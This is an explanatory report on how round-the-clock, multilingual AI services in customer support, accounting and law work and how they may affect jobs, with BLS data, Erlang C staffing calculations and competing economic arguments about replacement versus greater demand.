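# AI services at all hours and in many languages in accounting, law and customer support, and their effect on jobs

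## What the services do and whose work they enter

An AI agent is software that converses with people and can also act, for example by issuing a refund or posting an entry in a ledger. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of text. Companies use AI agents to answer their customers. Accounting firms and finance departments use them to sort transactions and prepare reports, and law firms use them to search court decisions and draft documents. The software runs at any hour and in dozens of languages, and a company can run one copy or a thousand at once. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, and millions still do, so the spread of these services directly affects their jobs.

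Call centres have long called the people who answer the phone "agents". In this report, "AI agent" always means software, and "representative" means a person who answers customers by phone, chat or email.

### One complaint, from arrival to close

Suppose a mobile-phone customer writes to her provider in Portuguese at three in the morning. Her card shows two $40 charges this month, but her plan costs $40. Most AI support services would handle her complaint roughly as follows.

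The customer types her message in the chat window of the company's app. (On the phone, a speech-recognition program would first turn her words into text.) She has logged in, so the software attaches her account number to the message. She does not wait in a queue, because the company can start another copy of the program whenever another customer writes.

The language model has no information about this customer, and its training data on phone companies in general is a poor guide to this company's refund policy. So before the model writes a reply, a search program looks through the company's help articles and internal rules for passages about duplicate charges and adds the best matches to the model's input, next to the complaint. The rules may well exist only in English, but many such programs can still match them to a question in Portuguese because they compare numerical representations of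 meaning instead of matching words.

Her billing records are in a database, which the model reaches through a tool. A tool here is a command that the company's programmers have made available to the model, such as looking up invoices, issuing a refund or changing an address. The model calls a tool by writing its name and the details in a fixed format. Ordinary software then carries out the command and returns the result to the model as text. In this case, the model looks up the last two months of charges, and the result lists two charges of $40 on the same date.

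The right next step depends on whether both charges have settled. If one is still pending, it may be a temporary hold that the bank will drop within days, and a refund would give the customer money she never lost. If both have settled, she has paid twice. Suppose they have, and the company's rules allow refunds of duplicate charges up to $50 without approval. The model calls the refund tool. A careful company programs the refund software to reject anything above $50, whatever the model writes. The tool returns a confirmation number, and the model writes a reply in Portuguese with that number, the amount and the date by which the money should arrive.

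The case then either closes or goes to a person, which the industry calls escalation. Companies set the triggers, such as an amount over the limit, records that contradict each other, a mention of fraud, or a customer's request for a human being. The representative who picks up the case usually receives the transcript and a short summary. If nobody on duty at three in the morning reads Portuguese, an escalated case in that language waits until the day shift, and only the cases that the AI agent can finish alone get round-the-clock service.

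The resolution rate, which vendors like to advertise, is the share of cases the AI service finishes without a person. It can overstate how many customers were helped, because some systems count a case as resolved when the customer gives up and closes the window without asking for a person.

Any of these steps can fail even when the others work. The search may return last year's policy, or the model may miss the word "pending". The model may also generate a rule that does not exist. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

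Accounting and legal products run much the same loop with different tools. When a payment appears in a company's bank account, the system can retrieve past entries for the same supplier, the model can choose the ledger account, and a tool can post the entry. Payments it cannot match go to a bookkeeper. A legal product searches statutes and court decisions and drafts a contract or a brief. In much legal work, every draft normally goes to a lawyer who checks it and takes responsibility for it, whereas customer support products escalate only exceptional cases.

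Companies were trying to spend less on customer support long before language models. Phone menus, which spread in the 1980s and 1990s, routed calls according to the keys callers pressed and let them hear a balance or pay a bill without speaking to anyone. From the late 1990s, many firms moved calls to outsourced call centres, often in India or the Philippines, where wages were lower and staff could cover the American night during their own working day. Scripted chatbots followed in the 2010s. They matched a customer's words to a list of topics and returned a prewritten answer, so they failed on any question the script's writer had not foreseen, and each additional language needed its own script. A language model removes the need for much of that writing, and one connected to tools can act on a complaint as well as reply to it.

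### The people who do this work

*Customer Service Representatives*, an occupational profile published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists duties similar to the steps above. Representatives listen to questions and complaints, review customers' accounts and make changes, process payments, record what they did, and escalate by referring customers to supervisors or more experienced colleagues. Training usually takes two to four weeks, though it can take several months in finance and insurance, where some representatives also need a state licence. Some call centres are open 24 hours a day, with people working the early and late shifts.

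Not all customer service representatives work in call centres. Retail trade employs 15 percent of them, and some of those spend their day handling returns in a shop. Insurance employs 12 percent. Business support services, which include outsourced call centres, employ only 8 percent, so most American representatives serve their own employer's customers.

In accounting, clerical and professional work belong to separate occupations. Clerks post transactions, assign each one to an account, produce balance sheets and totals, and reconcile the records by checking that two sets of figures agree and reporting any difference. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, employers do not usually require a certificate for this work. Accountants and auditors use the records that clerks keep. They examine financial statements for accuracy and compliance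 with the law, compute taxes, look for signs of fraud, and explain their findings to managers and clients. Most need a bachelor's degree, but only some need a licence. According to the Bureau's *Accountants and Auditors*, any accountant who files a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, must be a licensed Certified Public Accountant. The licence requires a national examination and, according to the profile's August 2025 edition, 150 semester hours of college coursework in all states.

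The line between licensed and unlicensed work is sharper in law. Paralegals gather the facts of a case, research the law, draft letters and contracts, and file papers with the court. Some employers want them to be certified, but the work doesn't require it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. Lawyers also do research and drafting, among other shared tasks, and may oversee the paralegals' work. They also advise clients and represent them in court, for which they typically need a law degree and a state licence, according to the Bureau's *Lawyers*. A paralegal and a lawyer can therefore work on the same contract, but only the lawyer may advise the client on it.

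The job counts below come from these five profiles. The pay figures come from the August 2026 editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational pages, including its overview of legal occupations.

| Occupation | US jobs | Median annual pay, May 2025 | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 (2025) | $44,770 | Rarely; some in finance and insurance |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 (2025) | $50,670 | No |
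| Accountants and auditors | 1,579,800 (2024) | $83,680 | For some work |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 376,200 (2024) | $62,890 | No |
| Lawyers | 864,800 (2024) | $159,670 | Yes |

Three of the counts are a year older than the others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives a newer count for accountants and auditors, 1,449,500 in May 2025. This count comes from an employer survey that excludes the self-employed and uses a different method, so the gap between the two figures does not mean that 130,000 accountants lost their jobs. For law, the most recent figure covers the whole legal services industry, which employed 1.2452 million people in July 2026, according to a preliminary estimate that FindLaw reported. That total includes paralegals and other staff as well as lawyers, but excludes lawyers who work for government or for companies in other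 industries.

The five occupations together account for about seven million jobs, though the counts come from different years. That is about 4 percent of the 170.3 million jobs in the US economy in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). Representatives, bookkeeping clerks and paralegals, who mostly need no licence, hold nearly two thirds of the seven million jobs.

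### Tasks, jobs and exposure

Much of the disagreement about AI and employment comes from confusing tasks, jobs and occupations. A task is a piece of work, such as reconciling a bank statement. A job is a position that one person holds, and it includes many tasks. An occupation is all the jobs with similar sets of tasks. AI agents take over tasks, and whether jobs disappear as a result depends on how employers and customers respond.

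Suppose ten representatives each spend 40 percent of their hours on order status and forgotten passwords, and an AI agent takes over all of it. The agent now does the work of four full-time jobs, but each representative still has 60 percent of their work. The employer can dismiss four people, keep all ten and answer the remaining calls faster, or grow until all ten are busy again. In each case the remaining calls are harder on average, because the agent handles the easy ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says more generally in its 2026 release that a new technology may change the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing overall demand for the occupation.

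Economists use "substitution" for AI doing work that a person would otherwise be paid to do, and "augmentation" for AI helping a person who still does the job. In the Portuguese complaint, the AI agent substitutes for a night-shift representative. If the same model drafted a reply for a representative to correct and send, it would augment her. Augmentation can also reduce the number of jobs. If software lets each of ten bookkeepers handle 25 percent more transactions, eight of them can do the work of ten, and the other two jobs depend on an increase in transactions.

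Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or assist with. Many claims about jobs rest on measures of exposure. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own ranking of occupations by exposure. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes the method, which combines five outside sources. Three are theoretical and rate how well AI's capabilities match what an occupation requires. For one of these, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues had experts and a language model judge whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half. The other two sources use records of activity on Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, mapped to tasks or broader work activities. The Bureau converted every score to a rank, took the median rank within each group of sources, and sorted 831 occupations into four categories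 from low to very high.

TechInformed reported that representatives are in the top category, along with 205 other occupations. The category covers about a quarter of the list. Occupations rated "very high" are more exposed than most others, but the rating doesn't specify how much of their work AI can do.

The ranking also does not distinguish substitution from augmentation. Under the 2023 test, writing notes after a call counts as exposed whether software halves the time a representative spends on it or writes the notes with nobody present. The five sources also treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, so they miss cases in which the rest of the job depends on one task that only a person can do. The theoretical scores are based on AI as it stood no later than mid-2023, several generations of models ago, so they probably understate what current systems can do.

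The Bureau warns that exposure is not a forecast of job losses, and recent data support this. The economist Gad Levanon compared two widely used exposure indexes, both included in the Bureau's ranking, with the federal occupational figures for 2025. The indexes rate much professional work at least as exposed as clerical work, but clerical and sales employment fell sharply while much professional and managerial employment grew. One index had a modest positive correlation with job growth (+0.28). A high score means that AI can affect the work, but not necessarily that employers will need fewer people to do it.

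### What is in dispute

Some people expect AI agents to replace most workers in these occupations because software that can do the tasks will do them for less money and at any hour. Others expect cheaper service to create more work, because customers will ask for more of it and small firms will buy accounting and legal help that they now go without. A third group thinks that a person must still be accountable for the accounts, the advice or the refused refund, however capable the software becomes.

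The Daily Herald reported that the number of representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025. It is unclear whether AI caused any of this drop, because a headcount doesn't show how much was due to AI agents rather than older self-service software, work sent abroad or weak hiring in general.

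## The case that AI will replace most of this work

People who expect AI to replace most of these workers argue mainly from cost. A customer support representative can hold one phone conversation at a time, in the languages she speaks, during her shift. To answer every customer at any hour in five languages, a company has to pay many people who spend much of their time waiting for a call. An AI agent can hold many conversations at once, at any hour and in many languages, and some vendors charge for it only when it settles a case. If it also does the job well enough, few employers will have a reason to keep paying people to do it.

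Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best-known holder of this view about customer support. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he described some areas of work as "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as his example. He said that the customer calls once, with no phone menu or transfers, and that the AI can do everything any representative at the company could, quickly and without mistakes (Thubron, *Sam Altman warns AI could wipe out entire job categories*). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs* (Roche, 2025) reports that two months later he was confident that many people who do support by phone or computer would lose their jobs to AI that did the work better.

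Altman has since softened his wider forecast. In May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that he had expected more entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear by then and was "delighted to be wrong", according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He had let an AI answer his messages, noticed how much people care about dealing with a person, and gone back to answering some himself. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* adds that he still expected customer support largely to disappear, but the Reuters story doesn't include this. The two positions are compatible, since people may want a reply from Altman himself but not care who refunds a duplicate charge. Altman also has a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells the kind of model that AI agents run on.

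Call-centre companies have a more awkward interest, because they sell hours of human work. TaskUs (2025), an outsourced call-centre firm with about 59,000 staff, announced partnerships with Decagon and Regal, which make AI agents. Its chief executive, Bryce Maddock, said their software should cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent while improving quality. This was a forecast in a press release, and Maddock described a "hybrid model" in which AI takes the simple, repetitive requests and TaskUs staff take the rest. TP, a much larger operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. The consultancy BCG (2025) lists among its projects one that cut a health-care company's call-centre costs by 30 percent and another to reduce an insurer's call-centre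 workforce by more than half within five years. BCG sells this kind of project, so these are probably not its typical results.

### Why long hours and many languages are expensive

Suppose a company wants to keep one seat filled, with somebody ready to answer, for all 168 hours of the week. A full-time representative is paid for 40 hours a week, but holidays, sickness, training and breaks take up some of that time. If she is available for 70 percent of her paid hours, she covers 28 hours a week, so the company needs 168/28 = 6 people to fill the seat.

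The number of seats a Portuguese line needs depends on how many calls come in and how long they last. If six customers call in an average hour and each call takes ten minutes, the line carries 60 minutes of conversation per hour, which telephone engineers call a load of 1. One representative could handle that load if each call came in just as the previous one ended. But callers arrive at random, so with one seat the queue would grow without limit.

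Call centres plan for this with the Erlang C formula, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published in 1917 while working for the Copenhagen telephone company. It gives the probability that a caller has to wait at all, for a load *A* and a number of seats *N* greater than *A*:

$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^k}{k!}+\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}$$

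A second formula then gives the share of callers who get an answer within a time *t*, where *h* is the average length of a call:

$$S = 1 - P_{\text{wait}}\; e^{-(N-A)\,t/h}$$

A common target is to answer 80 percent of calls within 20 seconds. With two seats for the Portuguese queue, the top of the first fraction is 1/2 × 2 = 1 and the sum below is 1 + 1 = 2, so a caller has to wait with probability 1/(2 + 1), or 1/3. Calls last 600 seconds on average, so few of those who wait get through in 20 seconds, and the second formula shows that the company answers only 68 percent of calls in time. With three seats, the top is 1/6 × 3/2 = 0.25 and the sum is 2.5. The probability of waiting drops to 0.25/2.75, or 9 percent, and the company answers 91 percent of calls in time. It therefore needs three seats, or 18 people, for work that would keep one seat busy.

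If the company serves five languages, with six calls an hour in each, and every representative speaks only one, it needs five separate queues, 15 seats and 90 people. The German speakers may be idle while two Portuguese callers wait.

Suppose instead that software translates both sides of every conversation as it happens, so that any representative can take any call. The five queues become one, with 30 calls an hour and a load of 5. Seven seats would answer 70 percent of calls in time and eight would answer 85 percent, so the company needs eight seats and 48 people. Serving several streams of customers from one group of staff, called pooling, takes fewer people because a rush in one language usually coincides with a lull in another. Here it removes 42 of the 90 posts, almost half, even if AI resolves no cases itself.

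Translation may lengthen calls, but that would not change the result much. If every call took 12 minutes instead of ten, the company would need nine seats and 54 people.

The size of the queues matters far more. With twenty times as many calls in every language, five separate queues would need 125 seats and a pooled one about 110, a saving of only 12 percent, because peaks already even out within a large queue. Pooling therefore mainly threatens the jobs of people who cover quiet hours and languages with few callers, and much less the Spanish or English day shift of a big American bank. The formula also assumes that calls arrive at a steady average rate all day and that callers never hang up, neither of which is true of a real call centre.

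### The cost of a case

The median American representative earns $44,770 a year, or about $21.50 an hour. Because she is available for only 70 percent of her paid time, staffing one seat for an hour costs about $30.75 in wages. In the five separate queues, 15 seats handle 30 calls an hour, so each call costs about $15.40. In the pooled queue, each call costs $8.20. At three in the morning, when perhaps one customer calls in an hour, that call costs $30.75. Benefits, supervisors, offices and software are extra.

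Zendesk, which sells customer support software, charges $1.50 for each AI resolution that a buyer commits to in advance and $2 for any other (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*). It bills only if the conversation stays closed for 72 hours and a second AI check finds that the customer's problem was dealt with, and it does not bill for escalated cases. A newer plan has a headline price of 99 cents per resolved issue, including issues that a person resolves. That price replaces the software licence fees for the buyer's staff but not their wages, so $1.50 to $2 is the better figure to compare with the cost of a representative's time.

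At $2 per case, AI costs about a quarter as much as American wages in the pooled queue and about an eighth as much in the separate queues. The gap is much smaller with outsourced call centres abroad. The research firm Gartner predicts that an AI resolution will cost more than $3 by 2030. Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) reports that this is more than many offshore representatives cost per case today.

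These comparisons assume that AI can finish every case. In practice some go to a person, and the number of posts does not fall in proportion to the number of calls. Tom Eggemeier, Zendesk's chief executive, told Tutova that AI resolves 80 to 90 percent of support interactions at the company's most advanced customers. The table applies the Erlang C formula to the five-language example, with the same target of answering 80 percent of calls within 20 seconds.

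| Arrangement | Calls an hour that reach people | Seats | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate language queues | 30 | 15 | 90 |
| One pooled queue with live translation | 30 | 8 | 48 |
| Pooled, and AI settles half | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| Pooled, and AI settles 80 percent | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| The same, but the remaining calls take 15 minutes each | 6 | 4 | 24 |

When AI settles 80 percent of the calls, the company still needs 18 of the 48 people, or 24 if the remaining calls are harder and take longer. Staffing falls by less than the number of calls because a small queue is less efficient to staff than a large one.

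Costs fall by less than headcount because software fees replace part of the payroll. If AI settles 24 of the 30 calls each hour at $2 each and three American seats handle the rest, the average call costs about $4.70 instead of $8.20, a saving of 43 percent. With four seats, the saving is 30 percent. Both figures are within Maddock's range of 25 to 50 percent, so savings in that range can mean the loss of half the jobs or more.

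For an offshore centre whose staff cost $3 a case, the same calculation gives a saving of only 9 percent with three seats, and with four seats the AI makes the service slightly more expensive. Large buyers may well pay less than Zendesk's list price, but at roughly current prices there is a strong case for replacing American night shifts and only a weak one for replacing the Philippine call centres that took over those shifts years ago.

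The replacement argument depends on the price of a finished case falling. Altman said in July 2025 that the cost of a unit of machine intelligence had fallen more than tenfold in each of the previous five years (Lichtenberg, 2025, *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*). If the price of a resolution fell from $2 to 20 cents, AI would cut even the offshore bill by more than half. Gartner's forecast points the other way. Both could be right, because a vendor's price also has to cover sales, integration and profit, and harder cases take the model more steps, so cheaper computation alone doesn't guarantee a lower price per case.

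### The professions

The best-known argument for replacing accountants and lawyers with AI is about the cost of expertise rather than waiting times. It comes from Richard Susskind, who has written about AI and law since the 1980s, and his son Daniel, an economist. They say professions exist because nobody can know everything. Society reserves certain work for lawyers or auditors, who in return maintain a body of expertise and apply it for everyone else. In *The Future of the Professions*, Susskind and Susskind (2018) argue that this bargain now serves people badly, because most cannot afford a first-rate professional, and many cannot afford one at all. If machines can spread the same expertise more cheaply, the bargain is no longer needed.

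They expect machines to both help and replace professionals for some time, but mainly to replace them in the long run, with the work done by machines or by people with quite different training who run them. This happens task by task, as a firm breaks a piece of professional work into parts, finds that many are routine, and gives those to software or cheaper staff.

The Susskinds argue that a machine can match an expert without copying how the expert thinks. They call the opposite belief the "AI fallacy", and they see it in professionals' usual objection that the important parts of their work need judgment, which machines lack. The Susskinds had made the same mistake. In the 1980s they built legal software by asking a leading expert to explain his reasoning, and they assumed that nobody could automate chess at the highest level because a grandmaster cannot explain his intuition. In 1997 IBM's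 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 330 million moves a second. The Susskinds argue that clients ask for judgment because they face uncertainty, so they would assess a machine by whether it handles uncertainty better than a person, whatever its method.

Richard Susskind goes further in *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'* (2018), arguing that clients want results, such as a tax return that complies with the law, and not professionals themselves. His best example is the courtroom advocate, who could lose work even though no robot is about to make a closing speech to a judge. If the parties submit their evidence and arguments online and a human judge decides from those, nobody makes a closing speech. If he is right, the exposure rankings understate the threat to lawyers, because they are based on the tasks that people do now.

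The tax example also shows how slowly replacement can happen. By the Susskinds' count, almost 48 million Americans were using online systems to prepare their returns by 2017, yet the United States still has well over a million accountants and auditors. Software can prepare returns for tens of millions of people while the profession remains large, because people with simple returns were never most of accountants' business.

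In a newspaper article, Susskind and Susskind expected most professionals to be replaced "within decades", by less expert people and new kinds of specialists as well as by machines. In their 2018 paper they predict redeployment into new roles in the medium run, not mass unemployment. Richard Susskind told company lawyers in June 2026 that for the next two to three years AI would mainly make legal teams more efficient, with less need for some junior work, according to *The Legal Profession Isn't Ready for What's Coming* (2026), a summary by Axiom, which hosted the event. He expects that by the 2030s AI will let people without legal training handle work that now goes to lawyers.

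Susskind has had to retreat on one point. *Susskind: "Harder than expected" to reduce legal work to lawyer-free process*, in Legal Futures, describes an article in which he and Neville Eisenberg, a former senior partner of a law firm, concluded that people had overstated how much legal work is pure process, and that "lawyers are needed for all legal jobs". A contract worth little can raise a very hard legal question, so a firm cannot sort its work by value and give the low-value work to non-lawyers. Susskind evidently thinks that better AI will change this, and the systems of 2026 are far better than the ones he had in mind in the 1980s. But his earlier prediction about routine work failed because that work was harder to separate from the rest than it looked, and cheaper AI does not by itself make it easier to separate.

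### What the argument assumes

The case for replacement requires adequate quality and a fixed amount of work, as well as few escalations. Altman simply asserted that the AI does not make mistakes. Thubron counters with the payments company Klarna, which gave two thirds of its customer service conversations to chatbots, then began hiring people again after its chief executive judged the chatbots' work to be of lower quality. A wrong answer costs more than the $2 if the customer calls back or leaves. Customers tend to notice wrong answers in support, but clients in law and accounting may not. A client can see that a contract was cheap but may not learn that it lacks a clause until she needs it. Susskind makes a similar concession when he says that what clients want may not be what they need.

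Every row of the table above assumes 30 calls an hour. Eggemeier, who sells the software, doubts that the number will stay the same. He told Tutova that he had contacted companies' customer service about ten times in the past week, more than in the whole of the previous year, and that people use service more when AI makes it instant. He expects the human share of the work to shrink because automated work is growing so fast, not because jobs disappear. Daniel Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, likewise says that machines displace people from some tasks and raise demand for people in others, and that the balance between the two effects decides how much work is left. In the five-language example, if the number of calls doubled and AI still settled 80 percent of them, the company would need 24 people instead of 18. If calls rose fivefold, 30 an hour would again reach the staff, and the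 company would again need all 48 people.

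## The case that cheaper service creates more work

Economists who expect these occupations to change or grow mostly accept that AI can do many of their tasks. They argue that the tasks left to people become more valuable, which would mainly affect pay, and that lower prices bring in customers who used to go without, which would affect the number of jobs.

### What happens to the rest of the job

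David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, wrote in 2015 that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it" (quoted on the website For Work / Against Work). For instance, if software finds the relevant court decisions in minutes, a lawyer can spend the rest of the day advising clients and base her advice on better research.

The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains this with a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. A job consists of *n* tasks, and the value of the output is the quality of every task multiplied together, so one botched task can ruin the whole. The worker divides her hours evenly, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time she gives it. Suppose AI takes over *k* of the tasks and does each one at a fraction *r* of her former quality. She spreads the same hours over fewer tasks,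 and her output changes by a factor of

$$r^{k}\left(\frac{n}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

For a bookkeeper with five tasks, two of which go to AI, the second part is (5/3)³, or about 4.6. Her output rises even if the AI does its two tasks only half as well as she did. A rise is plausible, but the calculation overstates it, because quality doesn't keep improving in proportion to time. A bookkeeper who spends an hour on a ten-minute reconciliation wastes most of the extra 50 minutes.

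In the model, jobs with few tasks are at greater risk. If AI takes over one task out of 20, the employer still needs somebody for the other 19, but a job with only one task disappears when AI takes over that task. Imas adds that firms will spend more to automate a job's last task than an earlier one, because they save a whole salary only when the last task is automated. By this reasoning, a representative who resets passwords all day is at much greater risk than an accountant who prepares the books, explains them to the owner and argues with the tax office. A reader commenting on the essay points out that the accountant may become more valuable with each task AI takes over, but that she is also at risk once it can do the last one.

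Pay also depends on which tasks software takes over. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. When software took over an occupation's simple tasks, the remaining work was harder, fewer people qualified for it, and pay rose. Pay fell when software took over the expert tasks, because more people qualified for the work that remained. Computers took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, and the clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the difficult tracking and pricing, wages fell by 13 percent, and employment grew by 175 percent.

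AI agents in customer support take the easy cases, so representatives will probably end up like the accounting clerks, with fewer jobs at better pay. Autor's argument about the value of the remaining work can therefore be right even if many jobs are lost. Autor and Thompson also doubt that people and AI will share support work for long. They think customer service may be following the same path as chess, where teams of a human and a computer briefly played better than either alone, until adding a human no longer helped.

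### How much demand has to grow

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, argues that lower prices can raise demand enough to increase employment. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold. Employment still grew, because consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold.

Whether cheaper service creates more work depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by one percent. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, roughly estimates it at 2.13 for cotton in 1810, 3.49 for steel in 1860 and 6.77 for cars in 1910. All three had fallen below 0.2 by the time their data series ended, between 1982 and 2007. His explanation is that people have many uses for cloth, but while it is expensive they buy it only for the most valuable ones. Each price cut makes many more uses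 worthwhile, until people have enough shirts and curtains and further cuts hardly matter. Employment in an industry therefore tends to rise for decades as productivity improves, and then to fall. American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011.

In Bessen's simple model wages are the whole price, so jobs grow whenever the elasticity is above 1. An accounting or law firm also pays for offices, software and insurance. Let *a* be the share of the price that goes to labour, *s* the share of labour per case that AI saves, and *ε* the elasticity. If the AI is free and firms pass on the entire saving to customers, employment changes by a factor of

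$$\frac{L_1}{L_0} = (1-s)\,(1-as)^{-\varepsilon}$$

Suppose labour is 60 percent of the price and AI saves 30 percent of the labour on each case. The price falls by 18 percent. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy about 10 percent more, and employment falls by 23 percent. If it is 2, they buy 49 percent more, and employment rises by 4 percent. Employment stays the same at an elasticity of about 1.8. The table shows what happens as AI does more of each case.

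| Labour saved per case | Fall in price | Jobs, elasticity 0.5 | Jobs, elasticity 1 | Jobs, elasticity 2 | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | −23% | −15% | +4% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 30% | −40% | −29% | +2% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 48% | −72% | −62% | −26% | 2.5 |

Better AI makes the test harder to pass, because the labour in each case approaches zero while the other 40 percent of the price does not fall. The assumptions are also generous. If the AI in the first row costs 5 percent of the old price, the price falls by only 13 percent, and the break-even elasticity rises from 1.8 to about 2.6. The break-even elasticity rises further if firms keep part of the saving as profit.

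### Where customers might want more

Bessen expects high elasticities of demand where a technology meets large unmet needs, and low ones where most people already have what they want. Good estimates of these elasticities for the three services are scarce. Diane Coyle complains in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that almost all economic studies of AI look at productivity, and few examine what the extra productivity will be for.

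Customer support looks like the field where cheaper service is least likely to create more work. People contact support because something has gone wrong, such as a duplicate charge, and cheaper service does not make such problems more common. Most callers already pay nothing for the call, so the benefit to them is a shorter wait. This can raise demand, since some people who now give up in the queue would get through, and others may get in touch more often, as Zendesk's chief executive does. But when AI settles 80 percent of cases, contacts must rise fivefold to keep the staff as busy as before, and it is hard to see what would cause so large an increase.

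Law has the best-documented unmet need. The Legal Services Corporation, which Congress set up to fund legal aid, commissioned a survey of about 5,000 adults on the civil legal problems of low-income Americans. Low-income people got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of their substantial problems, according to PSLS's *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022), a summary by a legal aid organisation. Three quarters of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem in the year before the survey, and 39 percent had five or more. More than half of low-income Americans doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap Report* (2022).

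Need on that scale doesn't automatically become paid work for lawyers. Suppose a lawyer charges $3,000 for ten hours on an eviction case. An 18 percent cut brings the bill to $2,460, which a family behind on its rent still can't pay. The family might be able to pay $300, but then the lawyer can spend only about an hour on the case, even if her other costs fall in step, and she needs ten times as many clients to stay as busy. Raising the share of problems that get adequate help from 8 percent to 100 percent would be a 12.5-fold increase, so in theory there is enough unmet need to supply those clients. But of the people who had not sought help with at least one problem, only 46 percent gave cost as a reason, so a lower price alone may not bring in the others.

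Legal aid offices usually charge their clients nothing, and their budgets limit how many people they can help. According to the Legal Services Corporation's *Justice Gap Research*, its first study in 2005 found that the organisations it funds turned away one person for every person they helped. AI could let the same staff help many of those people, but it wouldn't give the offices money to hire. New legal jobs are more likely to come from serving people and small businesses that would pay $2,460 for legal work but not $3,000.

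In accounting, the obvious new customers are small firms whose owners do the books themselves, but it is unclear how many would pay for an accountant at a lower price. Businesses large and small have also felt a shortage of accountants, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology’s Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*, which cites a Bloomberg analysis that found 340,000 fewer accountants than five years earlier. Where a firm is turning clients away, AI can do more work without putting anyone out of a job. Murray (2025) reports research finding that accountants who use generative AI can support more clients. Demand for monthly advice on cash flow or prices could well be elastic, but a company needs only one set of accounts a year for the tax office, however cheap they get.

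### Spreadsheets and document search

The electronic spreadsheet also made accounting cheaper, and clients asked for more of it. In the 1970s accountants kept a company's figures on large sheets of paper, and changing one number meant erasing and re-adding every column it affected. In *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* (Goldstein, 2015), Boston accountant Allen Sneider says one change could take a day. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, did it in seconds. Clients then began asking questions that had been too expensive to ask, such as what would happen if they hired more people or charged a little less.

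After 1980, the United States lost 400,000 accounting clerk jobs and gained 600,000 accountant jobs, according to Planet Money podcast figures cited in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. That is a net gain of 200,000 jobs, but few of the new jobs can have gone to former clerks, since accountants, unlike clerks, usually need a degree. The spreadsheet was also only one cause of the change. The whole economy grew over those decades, and the technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, points to new accounting rules that led firms to hire many more certified accountants. He also thinks today's accountants do a substantially different job under the same title.

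In law, the precedent is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents. In 1978, lawyers and paralegals went through six million documents for an antitrust case against the broadcaster CBS, at a cost of more than $2.2 million. In 2011, a software firm helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000, according to a newspaper report quoted by TaxProf Blog (2011). The cost per document fell from about 37 cents to under 7 cents, without adjusting for inflation. Yet Bessen wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2016 that the United States had gained over 50,000 paralegals and legal-support workers and a quarter of a million lawyers since 2000.

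I would not read an elasticity off those numbers.

Email gave companies far more documents to search, so the work would have grown regardless of price. The software also left people a great deal of work, since they still had to read what it found and decide what it meant. Language models can now do much of that reading.

Software development is a more recent test. Bessen's research group at Boston University, TPRI (2026), argues that better programming tools have led to lower prices, many new products and more developers. But two Federal Reserve economists, Crane and Soto (2026), find in *AI and Coder Employment* that growth in coding jobs has slowed sharply since ChatGPT appeared, and that a slowdown in the industries that employ coders does not explain it. There could still be more developers than before, but a boom in demand for them would normally speed up job growth.

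### Who does the extra work

The main reply to Bessen is that AI may also do the new work. The calculation above assumes that each additional case takes as much of a person's time as the existing ones. In a firm where 100 people handle 100 cases a week, a 30 percent labour saving and an elasticity of 2 would raise the caseload to 149 and the number of people needed to 104. If AI handled the 49 new cases without human help, the firm would need only 70 people. This is quite likely where the new customers could never afford a professional, because the cheapest product will be the one that involves no professional. Most people who prepare their tax returns online, for instance, create no work for an accountant.

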